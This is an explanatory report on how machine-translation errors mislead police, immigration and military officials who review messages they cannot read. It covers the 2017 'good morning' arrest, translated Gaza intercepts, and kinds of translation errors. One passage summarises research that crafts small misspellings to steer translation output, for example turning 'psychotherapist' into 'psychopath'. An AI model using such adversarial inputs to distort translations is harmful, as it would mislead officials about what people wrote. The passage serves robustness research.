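# Machine translation errors when officials review foreign-language messages they cannot read

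## How officials read foreign messages through translation software

Police officers, immigration officers and intelligence analysts often have to judge messages in languages they cannot read. The messages come from seized phones, social media accounts, intercepted communications or captured papers, and officials commonly read them through machine translation, using either a dedicated translation system or a general language model like those behind chatbots. Based on the translation, an official may disregard the message, pass it to a colleague, refuse a visa or order an arrest. In 2017, police arrested a man over a greeting that software had mistranslated.

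An official who cannot read a message in its original language has little besides the translation to go on, and a wrong translation can look the same as a right one. Agencies accept this risk largely because they have so much material to review. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the FBI had more than 75 terabytes of data to review, according to its director, Kash Patel, in *Kash Patel Uncovers Secret FBI Documents*, an opinion piece of May 2026. The data included more than 75 search warrant returns, and a single return can hold 180,000 messages. Patel estimates that reviewing one return takes six or seven analysts four or five weeks, working seven days a week. That comes to roughly 700 to 1,100 messages per analyst per day.

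Linguists have been scarce for decades. In 2001 a House Intelligence Committee report called staff with foreign languages the "most pressing need", as C4ISRNET (2018) recalled when the director of the National Security Agency proposed using AI to fill the gap. The US Government Accountability Office's *Special Operations Forces* (2023) found that most Army and Marine special operations units missed their language goals from 2018 through 2022. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) reports that fewer than 500 people across Britain's three armed services had a professional working level in a foreign language in 2016. It argues that armies should train linguists instead of buying software, which may well be right but would not help with messages already awaiting review. Abigail Haddad, a former AI engineer at the US Department of Homeland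 Security, writes in FedScoop's *How to use machine translation responsibly in government* that the alternative to an untested machine translation is sometimes no translation. Employees at one federal agency Haddad worked with were using Google Translate for somewhat sensitive material.

### From collection to decision

When officials seize a phone, for example, an investigator copies its contents (collection), and software translates the foreign-language messages into the official's language (translation). A keyword search, a classifier or a person then marks, or flags, messages that may be threatening or otherwise relevant. An official reads the flagged messages (review), then closes the matter, asks for more information or acts (decision).

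A reviewer without the language is an official at the review step who cannot read the original message. A language-qualified reader knows the original's language and variety well enough to judge what the message means. Variety matters because a person with good textbook Arabic may not understand Moroccan slang.

Several US agencies use tools that work roughly this way. Customs and Border Protection's Babel collects and translates social media content about travellers to help analysts spot potential threats, according to Immigration Impact. Another tool, from the firm NexusXplore, gives analysts possible matches to review by hand, and its output is not the sole basis for any action, according to a Homeland Security inventory quoted by Tech Policy Press. The FBI counts language translation among its "high-impact" uses of AI, MeriTalk reports. The value of manual review in such a system depends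 a good deal on whether the reviewer can read the original.

Flagging software can work on either the original message or its translation. A news service called Found in Translation gathered articles in 23 languages and translated them into English before sorting them into categories, according to *ONTS* (2014), a paper on a similar system. This approach lets one set of English tools serve every language. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (Chew, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) compared English-trained measures, applied after translation, with measures that run on the original text, and found the accuracy of the English approach adequate to excellent. The researchers tested this on tweets that they had translated into English and back again. The result is reassuring for a scholar studying thousands of tweets, because scattered errors may partly cancel out in the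 total, but an official deciding about one author has no such total.

Suppose the software mistranslates a harmless verb as "attack". If the flagging tool works on the translation, that word triggers the flag. The reviewer who opens the message then sees the same error, which feels like confirmation. If the tool works on the original, or if an informant who speaks the language sent the message in, the flag and the translation are at least partly separate readings. If a message flagged for violence then translates as a text about breakfast, the reviewer can see the mismatch and has a reason to call a language-qualified reader. The mismatch doesn't show which reading is wrong, since classifiers for the original language also make mistakes.

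Flagging messages based on their translations can also miss threats. If the software translates a threat as small talk, the message won't be flagged, and the reviewer may never open it.

### Fluency and adequacy

Evaluators have long scored translations on two separate qualities. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the translation is, regardless of what the original says. Adequacy is how much of the original's meaning the translation keeps. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the American ALPAC review of 1966 called these qualities "intelligibility" and "fidelity", and that evaluations by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the present terms in the early 1990s. Later US government evaluations scored each quality on a five-point scale, described in *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016). Judges score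 adequacy by how much of the meaning of a trusted reference translation also appears in the machine's version, and fluency by grammar and idiomatic word choice.

In an invented example, a man writes in his own language, "We are collecting Karim from the hospital on Friday, bring the children." The software produces "We are taking out Karim at the hospital on Friday, bring the boys." The output is fluent English. The name, place and day are correct, so a judge rating how much of the meaning survived might even give it a middling score for adequacy. But the family errand now reads like a plan to kill someone. A clumsy translation such as "Friday from hospital Karim we receive, children you bring" would score far worse on fluency but do much less harm.

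In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues call a translation "fluently inadequate" when it reads well but gives the wrong meaning. Such a translation is misleading if the reader also believes it.

In principle, a translation can be perfectly natural without being accurate at all. Flamich and colleagues imagine a system that ignores its input and prints random text in the target language. Its output would be natural but useless. They also prove, under their formal definitions, that for systems already close to the best attainable, any gain in naturalness reduces accuracy. Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The natural English translation, "My teacher is nice", omits the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds unnatural. The omission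 is trivial in conversation, but it may matter to an investigator trying to identify the teacher.

Officials who cannot read the original message can judge whether a translation is fluent, but they cannot check its adequacy, which is how well it conveys the original's meaning. Yet *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that fluency affects how much people trust a translation, independently of its adequacy.

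The direction of translation makes this worse. Consider a clerk in a federal office who uses software to write to residents with little English, a practice that the US Justice Department has encouraged, according to FedScoop. The clerk cannot read the translation that goes out. But the clerk can read the original, knows exactly what it ought to mean, and can reword a sentence that looks likely to trip the software. A resident who receives a baffling letter can ring up and ask. The official with the seized phone has none of this. The original is closed to the official and somebody else wrote it, so there is no rewording it, and asking the author may be impossible or may give the investigation away. (Specialists call reading inward "assimilation" and publishing outward "dissemination".)

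Translating into English also tends to hide errors. According to the GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*, a system learns to write good English from plentiful English text, but it can get a message's meaning wildly wrong when it has too little text in the source language to learn from. A message in a poorly covered language may therefore read as smoothly in English as one translated from French.

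### From rule-based systems to language models

Machine translation has become fluent fairly recently. Rule-based systems, which date from the 1950s, applied hand-written grammar rules and a word list, and struggled with idioms. Statistical systems arrived about thirty years later and chose the most probable rendering from a large store of existing translations. Neural systems, which Google Translate adopted in 2016, learn from examples and process whole sentences at a time. General language models can now translate too, and according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, they stand out for keeping a natural voice across long texts.

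As machine translation became more readable, its errors more often appeared in fluent text. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, tested statistical and neural systems on kinds of text that their training had not covered. The statistical output was mostly adequate but not fluent, while the neural output was mostly fluent but not adequate. Marianna Martindale's dissertation on misleading translations, *When Good MT Goes Bad*, likewise found that early neural models consistently produced fluent but inadequate output more often than statistical ones. Improving a system overall, for instance by adapting it to the subject matter, made such errors rarer. Both comparisons involve older neural systems, and current software is much better, but this type of error persists. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with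 Multiple MT Outputs*, cite work showing that more recent translation systems and language models still sometimes produce text detached from the input. The GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism* describes newer tools that change the meaning from one run to the next, with "grain" becoming "gas" and then "weapons".

### Triage, and acting on the machine output

How much harm such an error does depends on who reads the message next. In triage, officials sort a large pile of messages into those worth a closer look and those to set aside. *A (Proposed) User Study on MT-Enabled Scanning* (Martindale, 2022) describes this process in US intelligence work. An analyst who can't read the language scans machine translations and labels each document relevant or "nothing to report". Language analysts then translate the relevant documents properly before anyone analyses the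 contents and writes a report.

Even poor machine translation can help officials sort documents. David Place, an official at the Army's Intelligence and Security Command, argued in Government Executive's *Techno Translation* (2005) that software able to translate only 5 percent of the words was still worth having. A few correct place names and nouns can be enough for a reader to tell that a document concerns an arms depot.

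The alternative to triage is for officials to write a report, refuse a visa or send a patrol car based on machine output that no language-qualified reader has checked. Martindale describes reporting straight from machine translation as "not currently acceptable but tempting". It is tempting partly because neural output often looks good enough.

In triage, a reviewer who sees an apparent murder plan in the message about Karim passes it to a language-qualified reader, who opens the original, finds that it is about a family collecting a patient, and discards it. The error takes up a few minutes of a translator's time. If the reviewer instead acts on the machine output, the author may be jailed within days. Triage protects the author because the next person reads the original, and a second official reading the same English sentence would not provide that protection.

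Some translation errors hardly matter when officials sort messages by relevance but become serious when they report what a message says. Martindale gives the example of numbers and units. If the software changes thirty crates of rifles to three, the message is just as relevant, but a report that repeats the number will be wrong.

However, mistranslations during triage are tolerable mainly when they cause false alarms. Martindale and Carpuat identify two problems that a mistranslation can cause at this stage: irrelevant documents waste translators' time, and relevant ones may be missed. Martindale's slides illustrate the second problem with a project code-named HIGH NOON. In one translation of a sentence, the writer has to brief HIGH NOON to the General and so cannot go to lunch. In another, the code name is lost, and the sentence is about lunch at noon and what the writer "generally" has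 to do. An analyst who sees only the second version will mark the message "nothing to report", and it will never reach the translator who could have caught the mistake.

When agencies describe their translation tools, it is easy to confuse using them to find documents with using them to decide what a particular document means. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, wrote that the need for human translation "is substantially waning" (IARPA, 2021). It was describing its MATERIAL programme's software, which lets analysts search foreign text and speech in English. The claim is plausible for finding documents, but it would be much bolder if applied to deciding what one means.

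Patel's account of the FBI has a similar gap. He writes that the bureau's models translate with "roughly 80% accuracy", so that linguists can concentrate on the 20% that needs a human, but he does not say what the percentage measures. If it means that one message in five is mistranslated, a return of 180,000 messages would contain 36,000 bad translations, and linguists could concentrate on them only if something other than the wording of the translation identified them. Such a system would sort messages much better than what was available in 2005, but officials who relied on it alone to make a decision about one person's message would have a wrong translation one time in five on average.

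After an experiment with working intelligence analysts, Martindale and Carpuat recommend keeping the existing practice of not reporting from machine translation unless an analyst who knows the language has verified it. An officer who believes an attack is due that night may not have a linguist available or time for the check.

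## Arrests and military targeting based on mistranslated messages

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post in which he had wished people a good morning, apparently without first checking the machine translation.

### The "good morning" arrest

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a mistranslated Facebook post. He worked on a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank near Jerusalem. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) describes the photograph he posted on 15 October, which shows him smiling beside a bulldozer with a cup of coffee and a cigarette. He captioned it يصبحهم (*ysabbihhum*), a colloquial Arabic greeting. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to *Israel Arrests Palestinian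 Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (Haaretz, 2017), the newspaper report on which most later accounts rely.

The mistranslation led someone to notify the police of the West Bank district, which Israel calls Judea and Samaria. Haaretz does not identify who did so, or whether monitoring software played a part. The officers noticed the bulldozer and, because attackers had used such vehicles before, suspected the man of threatening to do the same. They arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. They questioned him, realised their mistake and released him after a few hours. He took the post down and declined to speak to the newspaper.

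News outlets differ on how much of this the police confirmed. The police spokeswoman Luba Samri told AFP that officers had detained a Palestinian for questioning on suspicion of incitement through his Facebook page, and had released him "immediately" once the suspicion proved false. The police would neither confirm nor deny the rest of Haaretz's story, according to the AFP report that Arab News published as *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). A spokeswoman for the West Bank district gave Magid roughly the same limited confirmation. Yet Haaretz wrote that the district police had confirmed the details, attributed the arrest to a translation mistake and agreed that the correct translation was "good morning". Different police offices may have given different answers.

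The arrest, the suspicion of incitement and the release are well established. The claim that no Arabic speaker read the post before the arrest comes only from Haaretz, which Magid cites as the source. This detail matters most because, if true, the error came from officers reviewing a post they could not read as well as from bad software. The police did not confirm it in their statements to AFP or Magid, but it is plausible, since an officer who knew the local dialect would have recognized the greeting.

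Facebook admitted that its translation systems had misinterpreted the post. Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in the company's language technologies group, apologised to the man and his family in a statement to Gizmodo (*Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*) and said that the company had taken steps to address "this particular issue". He did not explain the error or describe the steps.

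### Explanations of the error

Outsiders have had to supply the explanations, and many did so in the reader comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Several commenters were puzzled at first because they assumed the man had written *sabah al-khayr*, the "good morning" that beginners learn. AFP's reporters also saw no resemblance between the Arabic for "good morning" and Facebook's translation.

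His wording was less standard. A commenter named Lameen explained that *ysabbihhum* literally means "may He make them spend the morning", and that it seems to be short for a common colloquial wish that God give them a good morning. Another commenter suspected that the expression is more common in speech than in formal Arabic, and so might have been missing from the texts the software had learned from. A reader who entered the word into Google Translate that week got "Become them", which is also wrong but would probably not have alarmed anyone.

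The most widespread explanation is that the software confused the word with *ydhabbihhum* (يذبحهم), "he will slaughter them", which differs from the greeting by one letter. A commenter named Shachar pointed out that the output was too mild to fit this explanation. The Arabic verb for slaughter is common, so software that mistook the greeting for that verb should have produced "slaughter", not "hurt".

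Shachar later preferred a suggestion from Twitter that the software had in effect read *yusibhum* (يصبهم), from a verb meaning to afflict or hurt. This explanation also involves only one letter, though dropped instead of replaced, and it leads directly to the English output. It fits Haaretz's report that Arabic speakers thought the word could look like the verb "to hurt", and Magid's statement that one letter separates the greeting from "hurt them".

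Lameen suggested instead that the software read every letter correctly but chose the wrong meaning. Some dictionaries list "to attack by morning" as a sense of the verb in the greeting, though Lameen had never come across it and thought it a bizarre choice for the software. Choosing between meanings is a familiar problem. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024), a study of Arabic tweets about mental health, notes that Arabic social media posts usually leave out the marks for short vowels, so one spelling can stand for several words. In one tweet, a person with depression wrote of having no appetite for food. The word for "appetite" is spelled like the word for "the same", and readers normally tell them apart by context. Missing vowel marks would not explain the error in the greeting, because "attack by morning" and "wish a good morning" are senses of the same verb.

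The dropped letter seems to be the best explanation for "hurt", since it requires no further assumption, but it doesn't explain the Hebrew. One commenter said that translation systems often go through English when they have too few examples of a language pair such as Arabic and Hebrew. Another said that the Hebrew verb in Facebook's output can mean to strike, harm or insult, and that a related noun is the usual word for a terrorist attack. If the software did go through English, "hurt them" may have become a more threatening Hebrew verb, which Haaretz's English edition then translated as "attack them". This is speculation based on the commenters' guesses, and only Facebook's engineers could have confirmed it or ruled it out. One commenter reported that somebody had alerted the company on Twitter, and that no response had appeared in the thread.

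*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) opens by stating as fact that the system mistook the word for another that differs by one character. The evidence does not justify that confidence. The paper cites only Haaretz, whose English report does not mention a one-character error, although a Language Log commenter credits the newspaper's Hebrew edition with the slaughter theory.

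Their experiments do make a letter-level confusion more plausible. They searched for small misspellings that would make a chosen word appear in the output of translation software that reads text character by character. When they garbled the German word for "psychotherapist" in a sentence about a violin maker, the English output called him a "psychopath". These were deliberate attacks on German text, whereas the Palestinian worker misspelled nothing. Still, a dialect word missing from the training data may affect such software much as a typing error does, because in both cases the software has to translate an unfamiliar string of letters. Facebook had announced a move to neural translation in August 2017, two months before the arrest, according to International Business Times' *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post*. That does not establish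 whether its Arabic system worked on single characters.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also observe that it is much worse to translate "good morning" as "attack them" than as "fish bicycle". A nonsense phrase would not have led to an arrest, but "hurt them" is a short, grammatical phrase of the kind that police look for. The officers would have seen the same words on the screen whichever explanation is right. Facebook had placed a link under the translation for readers to rate it, but only someone who understood the original could have done so sensibly.

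### How the bulldozer made the words more credible

The photograph seems to have made the officers more confident, presumably because it had not come from the translation software and appeared to agree with the translation. The setting may have added to their confidence, since a reader who saw "hurt them" above a scene in an Israeli settlement would probably have taken "them" to mean its residents.

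But the bulldozer was weak evidence that the construction worker was planning an attack. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often bulldozers appear in photographs of people planning attacks than in those of other people, and anyone who posts from a building site is quite likely to have heavy machinery in the frame. The same picture showed coffee and a smile, which suit a morning greeting better than a threat, but an officer who already believed the caption had little reason to consider them.

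A hypothetical example shows how the officers could have gone wrong even with good software. Suppose that one in every 100,000 posts from building sites is a real threat, and that the software mistranslates one harmless post in 10,000 as a threat. Among 100,000 posts, police would then find one real threat and about ten harmless posts that looked threatening. Suppose also that a bulldozer is twice as common in the real threats as in the harmless posts. A post with both a threatening translation and a bulldozer would still be harmless five times out of six. Software this accurate would do very well in an evaluation, but most of the people whose translated posts looked threatening would be innocent.

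An Arabic speaker could have corrected all this by reading one word. It would have had to be someone who knew the spoken language, though. An officer with a few weeks of Arabic might have looked for *sabah al-khayr*, failed to find it, and gone back to the translation. (A more attentive beginner might have recognised the three root letters that the two greetings share.)

Police discovered the mistake while interrogating the man, according to Magid. Neither Magid nor Haaretz reports who noticed it. Because the interrogation was about the meaning of his own caption, the suspect may well have been the first person involved who could read it.

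### Translated intercepts in the Gaza war

A person whom soldiers put on a list of military targets has no chance to explain under interrogation what a word meant. A February 2025 Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military's use of commercial AI drew on internal company data and documents and on interviews, including with six current and former members of the Israeli army. It found that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to nearly 200 times its level in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

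According to an Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems, the military gathers phone calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance, then transcribes and translates them on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Analysts can search the results for particular terms, or for passages in which people give each other directions, and can cross-check what they find with the military's own targeting systems. The company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools after October 2023, but did not detail which ones. Transcribing speech before translating it can introduce further errors, since transcription software sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke.

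The military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any phone conversation translated from Arabic, and any intelligence used to identify a target. As described, this rule would provide the check that was missing in Beitar Illit. In a shorter version of the investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) wrote more loosely that a person who knows Arabic "is supposed to check translations".

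One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, the software used the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person verifying the translation did not notice at first, and people who had been talking about payments could have ended up on target lists. The officer caught the error but said he was there only by chance.

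The example is more worrying than the 2017 arrest in one respect, because somebody checked the translation and still missed the error. The Associated Press does not report whether that person knew Arabic. If they did not, the military was breaking its own rule, but if they did, the rule offered little protection. An Arabic speaker could miss the error because the word really can mean a launcher grip, so the Hebrew would look correct when compared with that word alone. The checker would have to go back to the rest of the conversation to see whether the speakers meant money or weapons. Listening to the original audio takes an extra step, according to the same investigation, and the officer worried that young colleagues, some of them under 20, would jump to conclusions under pressure to find targets quickly.

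The officer also described a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which the system had attached to several people's profiles as incriminating evidence. It listed at least 1,000 high school students due to sit an exam in one area of Gaza, and the files contained no other incriminating evidence. The Associated Press presents this as a classification error and does not attribute it to translation. It is relevant here because the officer caught it by looking at the document itself instead of relying on the system's classification.

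The only source for all of this is one anonymous officer, and the military declined to answer detailed questions about its use of commercial AI. The officer did not say that the "payment" error led to a strike, and he gave no dates, places or outcomes for the other targeting mistakes he mentioned. Later retellings are less faithful to the original account. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that a large language model had mistaken "payment" for "payload" and that people had been added to a target list before someone caught the mistake. In the original account, the other meaning was a launcher grip, nobody specified what kind of software made the error, and the addition to a list was only a possibility.

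In May 2025, Microsoft acknowledged that it had provided the Israeli military with AI services, including language translation, and said it had found no evidence to date that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). The company also conceded that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and it declined to answer questions about how its models had helped to translate and sort the intelligence behind airstrikes. Its statement therefore does little to contradict the officer's example, which concerns what a single analyst read on a screen.

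Former commanders have complained more broadly that the military had been losing the people who could catch such errors. A Washington Post investigation published fourteen months into the war reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, had cut Arabic language specialists while it restructured around engineering. By October 2023, engineering and technology jobs made up 60 percent of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had written in a book that technology could replace 80 percent of foreign-language analysts within five years. Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found that some of the military's systems for processing Arabic failed to interpret key slang words and phrases.

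The newspaper's sources also said that analysts could click through to the information behind a software prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. One former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew. A commander unaware that a machine was involved would not know to ask for an Arabic speaker to look at the original.

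Some messages mislead even when the translation is correct. According to one of the Post's sources, Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic for "watermelon", as a code word for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this use from talk about fruit. Flagging every mention would give analysts too many irrelevant messages, while ignoring the word would miss references to bombs. A reader qualified in Arabic has a better chance than the software of recognising the code from tone, context and knowledge of who is speaking, but fluency alone does not reveal a code agreed in private.

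### How such errors become public

The Israeli cases show two ways that officials come to act, or nearly act, on incorrect machine translations. In Beitar Illit, no one who could read the original message read it before the arrest. In the military example, someone reviewed the translation and approved it despite the error. These cases don't show how often this happens. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many translated messages officials reviewed, how many had errors that mattered, and how often officials acted on those translations, and neither the police nor the military has published these figures.

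Counting the known cases would not help much either, because a case surfaces only if someone who understands the original sees it after the error, recognises that the translation is wrong, and tells an outsider. In 2017 the caption's meaning came into question within hours because police were interrogating its author. The "payment" error came out because an officer happened to be present and later spoke to reporters. Court proceedings can also expose a bad translation, but a lawyer first has to learn that software did the translating. This has happened in the United States when officers relied on a translation app to ask a driver for permission to search a car. A traveller who is refused a visa over a mistranslated message may never find out which message it was.

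Even a confirmed mistake can be hard to trace to the translation. The Associated Press's sources said it is extremely difficult to tell when AI has caused a targeting error, because officers combine its output with many other kinds of intelligence. Similarly, in the bulldozer case, if the police had held the man for a month and then released him for lack of evidence, the file might have recorded a suspicious photograph and an inconclusive investigation, without mentioning Facebook's translation of the Arabic.

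Threats missed because of a mistranslation are even less likely to be discovered, since there is no arrest to report and no suspect to correct the translation. Investigators may find the warning only if an attack follows and they go back to the original message.

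## How translation software changes the meaning of a message

Facebook never explained how its software turned a greeting into "hurt them", but the way translation software works helps explain such errors. The software writes a translation one word at a time. When it cannot interpret much of the original message, it relies on what people commonly write in the reader's language. The result can be a normal sentence that has little to do with what the author wrote.

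### How the software picks its words

At each step, a neural translation system or a language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next. (In practice it works with pieces of words.) The probabilities depend on the original message and on the translation so far. If x is the original and y is the translation, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

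P(y|x) = ∏ P(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here y_t is the word at position t, and y_<t means all the words before it.

Suppose a message says a friend will collect a man from work, and translation software is choosing between "pick him up" and "take him out". It gives "take" a probability of 0.55 as the first word and "pick" 0.45. After "pick", "him" has a probability of 0.95 and "up" 0.99, so the whole phrase has a probability of 0.45 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.42. After "take", "him" has a probability of 0.9 and "out" 0.8, so the whole phrase has a probability of about 0.40. "Pick him up" is slightly more probable overall, but software that always writes the most probable next word will start with "take" and produce "take him out", which reads as a threat.

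Many systems reduce this risk by comparing several partial translations as they work. Language models often choose at random among the probable words instead, which is one reason the same message can be translated differently on each run. Either way, the official sees only one phrase, with no sign that another was about as likely.

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, splits the same quantity into two parts:

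P(y|x) ∝ P(x|y) P(y)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(y) is how common the translation is as a sentence in the target language, regardless of what the message says. P(x|y) is how likely the author would have been to write this message if they had meant y. Older statistical systems calculated the two parts separately, an approach called the noisy-channel model. Neural systems estimate P(y|x) directly, but the formula still helps explain why their mistranslations are so fluent.

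Suppose a farmer writes that he is bringing the goats on Friday, and "I'm bringing the goods on Friday" is ten times as common in English as the same sentence with "goats". If his word for goats was common in the software's training data, the message might be 1,000 times as probable under "goats" as under "goods", so the software favors "goats" by 100 to 1. If he uses a dialect word that was almost absent from that data, the message fits both sentences about equally well, and the software favors "goods" by 10 to 1, almost entirely because of P(y). Sentences with a high P(y) are ones people commonly write, so the mistranslation sounds natural, though it could also suggest smuggling.

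Real systems can make much worse errors. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) ran pandemic-related sentences through five commercial systems and looked closely at the languages with the worst scores. Google's Gemini turned a Kanuri sentence about Panama's face mask rule into one about the Panama Papers and how the wealthy hide their assets. Apparently it kept only the country's name, and "Panama" often appears with "Papers" in English text. Gemini also turned a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap into one about people who "should be killed immediately". The English version of that sentence mentions the soap's "killing action", so Gemini may again have kept a single word and produced a new sentence around it.

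Specialists use the term "hallucination" for a translation that reads well but is partly or entirely unrelated to the original. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes the problem as well known but not typical. The GDELT Project tested an older neural system that turned a Marathi sentence about the UN's human rights office in Colombia into a fluent one about Jehovah's Witnesses. The system turned an Azerbaijani version of the same sentence into nonsense about Braille, which would have alerted a reader to the error.

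### Errors that can create or hide a threat

In languages that the software covers well, a reviewer is more likely to see a small change than a wholly invented sentence. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs, in 109 languages, that most current systems mistranslate. A second contributor fluent in the languages checked each input. Because the inputs were chosen to be difficult, they show which errors remain but not how common they are.

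Several of the examples involve a word or phrase with more than one meaning. In recent French slang, *mon pain* ("my bread") means "my crush", and one writer says that Aloïs is no longer their crush and Luca now is. Llama 4 Maverick translated the first part as "Aloïs isn't my bread anymore", which is obviously wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash's translation, "no longer my boyfriend", is also wrong, but a reader would have no reason to question it. That error could matter to a visa officer checking an applicant's past relationships.

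A translation that drops a "not" reverses the meaning of a message and leaves the rest unchanged. Current models seldom do this with clean text. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) report that six open models preserved negation almost perfectly in tests using short sentences with a plain negative word and longer ones adapted from a standard test set. Translating a "not" seems to be easier for models than reasoning with one. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and the models answered as if the "not" were missing in 37 to 71 percent of cases.

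Nguyen and colleagues could add or remove a sentence's negation by shifting a model's internal activity in a single direction, often without disturbing the rest of the sentence. A translation that has lost its "not" can therefore look as good as one that has kept it. Messy text and less common languages are harder to translate. Bansal and colleagues found a Lingala sentence saying that Pakistan would not evacuate its citizens from China. Gemini translated it as saying that Pakistan was launching a person into space with China.

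Software can also change who is speaking, acting or being threatened. Chinese writers often leave out pronouns that a reader can infer, but English usually needs a subject. A message that reads, word for word, "tomorrow go find him" may describe the author's plan or somebody else's. In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (Li, Chen and He, 2026), two bilingual annotators judged translations of 120 sentences with such gaps. The best of the seven models tested, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1-mini, handled only 44 percent of the missing pronouns correctly. Stronger models are now available.

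Sometimes the original is ambiguous, and a good translation should leave it that way. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", in which "his" could refer to either man. If the sentence were about "his gun", a translation that identified one man as the owner would add evidence that the message does not contain.

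Translation software can also make strangers sound like relatives. Koreans politely address elderly women they don't know as *halmeoni*, "grandmother". The Last Translation Benchmark includes a conversation in an apple shop where a shopkeeper addresses a customer this way. Most models translated the word as "Grandma", as if the two were related.

Idioms cause trouble whether or not software translates them literally. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of how well language models handle Saudi Arabic, includes the expression "hit it and catch it", which describes someone who acts first and deals with the consequences later. In a file about violence, a literal translation might look incriminating, though its odd wording would at least warn the reader that something could be wrong. In Catalan, a person who is "a melon to be opened" is an unknown quantity. Zouhar and colleagues report that when a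 speaker said this about a new employee in a recording, the speech model Voxtral Small produced "The new hire is a bad egg". The model treated the phrase as an idiom but substituted the wrong English one, which turned a neutral remark into an accusation.

The same model translated a sarcastic German remark, roughly "well, you really made a great job of that", without the sarcasm, as "Well, you did a great job." If the remark had been about a bombing, the translation would have turned contempt for the bomber into praise.

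Translation can just as easily lose the signs that a statement is hearsay or quotation. A Turkish verb can take the ending *-miş*, or a variant of it, to show that the speaker only heard or inferred what the sentence reports. English has no such ending, so the translator has to add a word like "apparently". Without it, "apparently he bought a gun" becomes "he bought a gun". Machine translation may be prone to this kind of loss. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) found that machine translation, unlike human translation, narrowed a text's vocabulary, particularly its words about knowledge and certainty.

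Finally, translation software sometimes adds information that is not in the original. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe errors they encountered at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. One English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, but the Dutch translation had "North Korea's" instead of "its". The guess is reasonable and may be right, but it is still an addition. Vasileva and Sim found additions of only a word or two the hardest to detect, because they fit the subject and the grammar. If software added a name in the same way to a message that reads only "we know where he lives", the police would see a named victim whom the original did not identify.

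### Why private messages are harder than news

Translation systems have learned largely from formal text such as news reports, official documents and web pages, because these sources provide the most sentences paired with human translations. People write differently to their friends. In *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026), 619 of 1,183 posts from a Chinese platform contained slang or newly coined words. When such words were rare in a system's training data, P(x|y), the probability of the original message given the translation, is less effective at keeping the translation faithful.

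Arabic is also difficult to translate because many people type it in Latin letters and numerals, a practice called Arabizi, in which *7abibi* means "my love". Arabizi has no standard spelling, and *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of Algerian comments that contained 69 spellings of *in sha' Allah* ("God willing"). Arabizi can show the short vowels that Arabic script omits, but it also merges sounds that the script distinguishes. *Matar* can mean "airport" or "rain", so a remark about the weather may be translated as one about an airport.

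Some Arabic speakers, especially in Egypt, told Keleg and colleagues that they had given up Arabizi, while others said they still use it often. Earlier research mostly treated it as noise to convert into Arabic script, according to *Nile-Chat* (2025), which introduced a language model for Egyptian Arabic that handles both scripts. Conversion can produce the wrong word, in which case the translation software receives a correctly spelled Arabic sentence about an airport and translates it without difficulty.

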